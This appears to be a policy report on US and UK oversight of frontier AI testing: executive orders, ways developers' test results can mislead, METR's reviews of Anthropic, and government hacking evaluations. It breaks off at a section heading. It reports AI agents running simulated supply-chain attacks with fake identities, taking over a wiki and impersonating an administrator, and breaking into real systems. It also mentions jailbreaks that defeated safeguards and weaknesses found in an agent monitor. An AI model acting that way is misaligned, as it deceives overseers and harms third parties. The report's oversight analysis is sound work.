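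### A first step that left some powers unused

The order's defenders mostly agreed that it was incomplete. Friedler and colleagues called it an important step but noted that a president cannot create new agencies or new regulatory powers over companies by executive order, and that the next president can undo such an order. Toner said the order was "putting the ball in Congress's court". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told reporters much the same, according to The Washington Times. At the 2024 hearing, Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, quoted witnesses whom Republicans had invited to an earlier session, including one who had called the order and the budget office's accompanying memo "a big first step" and urged Congress to act.

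This is a good defence of the failure to make developers hire auditors, but a weaker one of the failure to plan any inspections, which the Act expressly mentions. The administration may have had good reason to be cautious, since a lawsuit over an intrusive inspection could also have put the reports at risk. But it could have asked developers to report who had tested their models, and on what terms, without claiming any power beyond the one it was already using.

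### What the Commerce Department's own advisers recommended

Commerce had heard the case for outside evaluation from one of its own agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability published that March, called for both internal and independent evaluations. A company's own assessments help it find risks and give outsiders something to check. Independent evaluators can then verify the company's claims or measure its systems against outside benchmarks. NTIA said that independent evaluations, including audits and red-teaming, "may be necessary" for the riskiest systems, and that legal requirements might be too. Its advice was not binding, and the reporting rule that Commerce proposed six months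 later did not require outside evaluation.

Organisations that had commented to NTIA disagreed about whether accountability measures should be compulsory, and AI developers were on both sides. Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, either through NIST or by giving researchers access. OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on matters such as testing before deployment. The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, wanted mandatory audits. The US Chamber of Commerce and others thought voluntary commitments were enough, and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted the government to encourage self-assessment by companies' internal teams.

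Some supporters of binding rules were wary of audits. Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, rejected self-regulation but also distrusted regimes that rely mainly on auditing, especially by a company's own staff or contractors. In their view, such regimes tend to strengthen the largest companies, overburden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law.

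PricewaterhouseCoopers, an accounting firm that could expect to sell AI audits, proposed in its comment to NTIA that companies be required to disclose any third-party assurance they had obtained, or explain that there was none. Section 705 would have supported this milder requirement more easily than a compulsory audit, because companies would only have to provide information. The Bureau of Industry and Security could have added a question about assurance to those it planned to send developers each quarter.

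## How far can developers' own test results be trusted?

The reports that developers sent to the Commerce Department under the 2023 order are confidential, so outsiders can't check them. A few outsiders have since examined other claims by the same companies and found little that was plainly false. In some cases the evidence was too weak to support the conclusion, or the company's public wording was more reassuring than its private view. In at least one important case the developer was right. There are only a handful of such cases, and nearly all of them needed the developer's cooperation, so they may make the industry look more reliable than it is.

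### How an accurate report can mislead

A company's choice of which tests to run can determine the result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. Both figures are accurate, so a company could use the first to advertise the model and the second to reassure a regulator.

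Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Researchers call this effort elicitation. They might rewrite their instructions to the model, give it better tools or let it try many times. Suppose that Tern, the invented model, can break into a certain kind of server in 2% of its attempts. One attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts is

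1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

A company that let Tern make one attempt could truthfully report that Tern had failed to break in, even though an attacker who made a hundred attempts would probably succeed. The company's testers could do this without intending to mislead anyone, because they have a launch date to meet and little reason to keep looking after a test finds nothing.

A company can also choose which results to publish. Suppose Tern helps novices plan a biological attack, but one small trial in five would miss the effect by chance. If the company's biologists run five trials, the chance that at least one misses the effect is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The company could then publish only that trial, without falsifying any numbers. Medical journals ask researchers to register clinical trials in advance to prevent similar selective reporting.

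Late publication can mislead too, because companies use their newest models internally before the public hears of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gives an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anyone looking only at its public models could argue that its progress had made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that this argument fails once the unreleased models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

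Finally, developers usually set the thresholds that their results have to stay under. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed these changes near the front of the report, and early thresholds may well need revising. But the company presumably knew how its latest models were performing when it made the changes, and most readers did not.

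### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports more than once. Its reviews have focused mainly on whether AI is speeding up AI research. If it is, dangerous abilities could arrive before companies or governments are ready for them.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. Anthropic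 was probably right, but readers couldn't reliably tell that from its report.

The disagreement over the August report was more serious. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

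The public statement was not false, but the number two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. A reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was below the threshold, while a reader of the private one would have thought it was close to the threshold and possibly over it.

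In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR did not accept Anthropic's account of how close those models were to the company's early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it.

### How METR made its own estimate

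On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa notes that the evaluators neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

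METR began with an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The research organisation Epoch designed the index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of the tasks was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

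METR therefore weighed the index alongside the interviews and the other internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

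A doubling on METR's measure would not automatically cross Anthropic's threshold, because the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate of the earlier period, while METR compared against the whole period. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold anyway. That week Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

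Developers' figures can also make AI look more powerful than it is. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had already questioned even a fourfold gain from an earlier model. Such a claim may alarm a safety researcher and impress an investor, so outsiders can't assume that a company will always want to play down what its models do.

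### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's study. METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

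That concern is reasonable, but it is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public, not from a government. Officials who collected the same material under the Defense Production Act would normally have had to keep it confidential. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the study, wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

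For now, readers have to trust METR on matters where they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR doesn't sell Claude, but METR listed some reasons for caution about its own position. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

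Some outside reviews are less thorough. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, but reviewers who see only a company's own argument can test its logic and still may not learn what the company left out.

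Heavy redaction is also avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### An outside test that agreed with OpenAI

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reached much the same view as OpenAI about the hacking ability of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's safety policy gives its highest rating, "Critical", to a model that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI said that the model's early evaluation results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical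 level. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

The institute tested all three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network named Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had no deliberate way in, although designers of such exercises often plant one, and its design had gone through a security review. The models therefore had to find a route of attack as well as follow it.

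GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network without human help on all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute said when it announced the results on 1 December that they supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also fits OpenAI's ratings, because a network that every model could enter would not have helped distinguish High from Critical.

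The institute turned off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test, which is sensible for measuring ability but doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released product. The attack was also easier than it would be against a well-run company, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result bears more on OpenAI's second condition than on its first, since one simulated network is not "many" real-world systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously, saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

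Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, also found a sharp rise in ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular is closer to a second-party tester than the institute is, but their different tests both showed a rise.

This agreement is good evidence that OpenAI measured its models' hacking ability competently. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can believe a developer who says a model is safe, because OpenAI was reporting a danger. A company has less reason to invent a finding that will bring it extra scrutiny and costly safeguards.

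OpenAI's more reassuring claims are a harder test of how far its results can be trusted. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it acts more as its developer intends, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In September the UK institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of a set of simulations. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, says that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects, without touching any real system. Both accounts can be true, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still behave badly. But only the institute's figure indicates how often the model misbehaves, at least in the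 situations it simulated.

### The voluntary commitments of 2023

Some developers had promised outside testing before the 2023 order. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first commitment was to internal and external red-teaming, covering dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. Others included protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models could and could not do. The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released. No regulator was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

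In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored what the 16 companies had made public against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company that guarded its model weights well but wrote nothing about it would score zero, while one that described a mediocre red-teaming exercise at length could score well. Still, a public promise of external red-teaming is of little use to customers who can't find out whether it took place. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish verifiable accounts of how they meet their commitments.

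### When developers publish bad news about themselves

Developers publish damaging results as well as flattering ones, and their reports would be of very little use if they didn't. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level.

Anthropic also disclosed in its August report that its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap the company had not noticed earlier. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic raised its risk rating in two of four categories, though neither rating went above "low".

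These disclosures count in the companies' favour because they show that staff look for bad results and that managers will sometimes let them publish what they find. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, began as a sceptic of such reports and changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it did not have to. But he added a condition, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", and readers cannot tell from the disclosures whether it holds, since a company that published only its bearable failures could produce a report very similar to that of a company that published them all.

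Some evidence suggests that bad news can come out late. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board to work together, and impersonated one of its administrators. The public learned of this in early September, but OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026).

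Estimating how much goes unreported would take a second, independent search. If an inspector went through Tern's records and found ten serious failures, six of which the company had already published, a reasonable first estimate would be that the company publishes about 60% of them. That estimate would be too high if the failures easiest for the inspector to find were also the ones the company was most willing to publish. Outsiders have begun such searches on a small scale. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents, as it stood on and before 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this.

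## What could government testers examine, and could a developer refuse?

Government scientists can check some of a developer's claims by testing the model themselves. By May 2026, the US testing body had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers gave it access voluntarily and could legally refuse, because no US law required them to provide a model.

### How the US institute got access

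The Biden administration announced the US AISI in November 2023, within days of the order. It placed the institute inside NIST, which develops measurements and technical standards but cannot license or fine AI companies. NIST formally established the institute in February 2024, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The consortium that supported the institute's work included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, companies whose models it hoped to test.

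The 2023 order required developers to send reports to the Commerce Department, but it did not require them to hand over their models. The institute had no statutory power of its own to demand a model, so it had to negotiate for access.

At the end of August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's "major new models" before and after their release, and would research with each company how to evaluate and reduce risks. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* adds that the institute would work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

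Neither side published the full terms, so outsiders could not tell who decided which models were "major", how long before a release the testers would get them, or whether a company could veto a publication. The Congressional Research Service later noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

In *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024), Stephanie Haven, a technology policy fellow at Berkeley who had worked on safety at Meta, judged the deal on transparency, expertise, accountability and whether it would work in practice. She thought the promise of access was a good start but was less sure about expertise, because leading AI researchers could earn close to $1 million a year in industry and NIST was reportedly short of money. Accountability was the weakest part, because the announcement did not define what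 kind of finding would call for action and named no penalty for a company that ignored one.

Haven also had a precedent. In 2023 the leading developers made a similar pledge to the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had let it test models before release. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but Haven could not establish whether it had shared any beforehand. The institute reported "real engagement" from the leading companies, but it depends on their goodwill and so has reason to be polite about them.

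Some of the difficulty was practical. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico in April 2024 that testing before deployment was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". Haven explains that a company has to give outsiders secure access to an unreleased model and fit their work into a launch schedule. The tests are better if the company keeps talking with the testers, but this is more disruptive and takes more of everyone's time than simply handing over the model.

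### What the institutes tested in 2024

The US and UK institutes published two joint evaluations before the Biden administration ended. The first was of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and the second was of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Claude evaluation also covered the model's safeguards.

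Each institute ran its own tests. In many of them, the model worked as an agent through software the testers had set up. The software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the model's actions so far. The model replied with a command, such as one to run a program. The software carried out the command in a sealed-off virtual machine, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This continued until the model succeeded or ran out of turns.

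The testers also tried to avoid weak tests that make a model look harmless. They ran early versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks, checked the results for signs that a technical fault was holding the model back, and fixed what they found before the full run. For o1, specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped with the hacking tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, and few private auditors could call on such a group of specialists.

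These were the main scores, each beside that of the best older model in the same test:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
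| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these differences are small. On the US hacking challenges, Claude solved 13 of the 40 and the best older model solved 14. The institutes reported a standard error with each average, a measure of how much the score might have changed with a different choice of tasks. For Claude's 32.5% it comes to

√(0.325 × 0.675 / 40) ≈ 0.07

or about seven percentage points, nearly three times the gap between the two models. The o1 result is more telling. It solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, and three cryptography challenges that none of them could.

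In the o1 evaluation, each model had ten attempts at each hacking challenge. The o1 model solved 45% of the challenges at least once, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 35%. If it had had a 35% chance on every attempt at every challenge, it would have solved almost all of them within ten attempts. It solved fewer than half, so some challenges were within its reach and others were beyond it even with ten attempts. An official would have needed both percentages to see this difference between challenges.

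The US institute tested Claude on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude did significantly worse than human experts on most of them, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. But when the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A developer that had tested the model only without the software could have accurately reported that experts still did better. The UK institute also tested biology but kept its findings private.

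The US institute got past the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The UK institute reached the same conclusion using both public and private jailbreaks. Both noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model, but the published reports do not indicate whether it changed anything as a result.

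### The limits the institutes stated

In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn readers not to take the results as a sign that the model is "safe or appropriate for release". The testers measured a narrow set of abilities at one moment, during what they call a limited period of access, and did not give the number of days. They expected real users to find better techniques and to get past the safeguards more thoroughly. They also spent far less on running the model than a person would cost for the same work, so an attacker with more money might get more out of it.

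Access to o1 was worse in that the institutes received an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so they had to build workarounds. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests, and they make no claims about any other version. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. This made it easier to measure what the model could do, but the results did not cover the complete product.

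Publication let outsiders find mistakes. NIST's summary says o1 scored 36% on the UK's apprentice-level hacking tasks, behind the best older model at 46%, but the technical report gives 46% for both. NIST updated its summary in February 2025 and did not change the 36% figure. The machine-learning scores also seem inconsistent. Claude scored 57% in November and was on the list of models that the institutes compared with o1, yet the best older model in December scored only 49%. Changes in the set-up may explain this, which is a reason not to compare scores across the two reports.

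OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's safety report for the launch, mentions the institutes' tests in one sentence and leaves out the results. The institutes published those results thirteen days after the launch, and their Claude report came four weeks after that model's release. The companies had seen early findings in time to act on them, but customers had not.

### The exercise that NIST did not publish

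In October 2024, participants in a NIST red-teaming exercise found 139 ways to make AI systems misbehave. WIRED later revealed that NIST had never published the report, even though the testers had finished their work. Without it, other companies could not check their own products for the same faults, and researchers could not judge how serious the 139 were. Government testers are independent of the company, but their superiors may have their own reasons for withholding results.

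### From the US AISI to CAISI

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, dropping "safety" from the title. It still got access to models through agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities, mainly national security and the state of international competition in AI.

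By then its access had improved. Developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and the agreements allowed for tests in classified settings. A group of experts from across the government gave regular feedback. OpenAI, which describes its agreements with the American and British bodies as voluntary, credits them with security improvements. The joint work included attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse and searches for security flaws in finished products. The best argument for cooperation is that a company that trusts the testers may give them an unreleased model without its safeguards, which a court order probably wouldn't achieve.

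On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. At the end of the month Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, wrote to two White House officials about the reports. The letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), praised CAISI for publicly showing how Chinese models compared with American ones and where they had security flaws, so his complaint was partly about competition with China.

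CAISI was also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials said the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared findings would be softened to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

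The administration had by then renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It was still publishing some material, and on 24 November it asked for public comments on draft guidance, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the administration's preferred term for AI, and uplift is the extra help that a model gives someone with a task, which Tern's makers tried to measure with their forty volunteers. Such guidance covers how to run a test but doesn't include results for any particular model.

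### How the 2026 order differs from the 2023 one

President Trump signed the 2026 order on 2 June. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown that a model could find and exploit hidden flaws in real software without human help. The administration had repealed its predecessor's reporting duty, but now wanted early access to such models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI.

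The 2023 order required developers to send the government information about their models, including the results of tests they had already run. The 2026 order invites them to hand over the model itself. This gives the government much better evidence when a developer cooperates, because officials can run their own tests, but a developer can also refuse and provide nothing. In 2024, it would at least have had to answer Commerce's questions.

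The 2023 and 2026 orders also used different criteria to select models. In 2023, a company could work out from its training plans whether it would pass 10^26 operations. The 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and set a threshold on them. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Measuring ability makes more sense than counting operations, since a small model can be good at hacking. But developers cannot look up the secret threshold, although they can ask the government whether their model qualifies.

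The 2023 order covered biological weapons, hacking, influence operations and self-replication, while the benchmarks in the 2026 order cover only hacking. Tern could troubleshoot virology experiments better than most graduate students, but it would fall outside the 2026 order if it were mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test Tern's biology skills under a separate agreement, if Tern's makers had signed one.

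The 2023 order did not require developers to report before releasing a model. Under the 2026 order, they may give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer three and still meet the terms. The period is counted back from the release to partners, which may come before the public release. If Tern's makers planned to give it to a few banks on 25 October and everyone else on 10 November, the government could have it from 25 September at the earliest.

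Responsibility also moved from Commerce, which ran the reporting scheme in 2023, to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which lead the work in 2026. They have to consult several bodies, including NIST, the home of the government's civilian AI testers.

Finally, the 2026 order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use that section as the basis for a licence, but they keep the powers they hold under other laws, and Congress could still pass a new law. The 2023 order had not created a licence either, though some of its opponents feared it would lead to one.

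### A framework that outsiders could not read

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), published two days later, the White House said the agencies had met the deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

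There are good reasons to classify the benchmarks. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and some questions would describe real weaknesses in government systems. The case for classifying the rules of participation seems weaker. These rules cover matters such as how a company applies, how long a review lasts and what happens to the company's secrets. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview that big companies received. Small developers can't prepare for a review if only their larger rivals have read the rules.

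### What supporters and critics said

Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called Trump's order an important first step. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen), he explains that it should give defenders a head start, because they can use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. Trump nearly signed that draft in May, but withdrew it over concerns that the delay would hurt American companies competing with China.

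Ferren expected the American developers to take part, if only to avoid stricter rules later. He was more doubtful about the benefits. Finding flaws is often easier than installing the fixes, which school districts and water plants struggle to do. Other models, including ones anyone can download, may soon be as capable as those under review.

His colleague Vinh Nguyen defended voluntary access, arguing that the government "cannot assess what it cannot see". He thought the results would depend less on the legal text than on whether both sides treated the access as real collaboration. He also said the government should examine whole systems, because a model that looks unremarkable on its own can become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. The definition of those systems would need to be broad enough to include the dangerous ones but narrow enough not to overload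 the few people who can examine them.

The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. It added that collecting details of so many powerful models in federal systems would create a target for attackers. Republicans had made the same complaint about the 2023 order's reports.

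The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. The federation would bring in research centres that the government funds but does not run directly, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but it would fix this weakness without making any benchmarks public.

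Others doubted the administration more than the design. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that cuts to agencies, contradictory impulses on regulation, and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. It cited a ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, imposed only days after the order. The ban also suggests that developers may not be entirely free to refuse a voluntary review, because a company may agree to one after seeing that the government can restrict a model without it.

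The White House turned to private auditors in September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment that included independent audits and a board committee to review each company's internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The administration still left companies free to skip the audits.

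### Is government testing an independent audit?

The 2024 tests were good third-party evaluations for their time. The institutes took no fees from the developers, ran the tests themselves with both public benchmarks and privately developed tasks, and published their methods in enough detail for an outside reader to find an inconsistent figure. But the tests were not audits, because the institutes declined to hold the models to any standard and did not check whether Anthropic or OpenAI had kept the promises in its own safety policy.

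The 2026 process comes closer to an audit because it measures a model against a threshold, though that threshold is secret. The process is useful for identifying models that are skilled at hacking, but it doesn't assess whether their developers have done enough to make them safe. Crossing the threshold doesn't count as failing. The main result is that the government asks for early access, which the developer can decline.

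If developers can refuse testing, the results are a less reliable guide to the models that nobody tested, even if every completed test is accurate. Suppose that ten frontier models come out in a year and two are dangerous. The makers of the eight safe models and one of the dangerous ones agree to testing, but the maker of the other dangerous model declines. The testers would find one dangerous model among nine and put the rate at 11%, when it is really 20%.

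Few developers would refuse outright, because refusing would look bad. They can more easily agree and then bargain over the terms, by offering a week instead of a month, an earlier version of the model, or one with its safeguards switched on. Testers who push too hard risk losing access to the next model. Even the UK institute's December 2026 tests of OpenAI's models, which were far more demanding than anything from 2024, depended on an agreement that OpenAI describes as voluntary. The European Commission has a stronger position because EU law gives it powers to obtain access to a model.

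Without such a law, it would have helped if the US AISI had published which models it asked to test, which ones it received, how many days it had with each, and whether the safeguards were off. Publishing this would not have revealed trade secrets or helped anyone build a weapon. Developers could still have refused testing, but their customers would have known.

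## What audit would California's SB 1047 have required?

In August 2024, the month the US AISI signed its voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The auditor would have checked whether the developer complied with the bill's requirements, but would not necessarily have tested the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

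### Which models the bill covered

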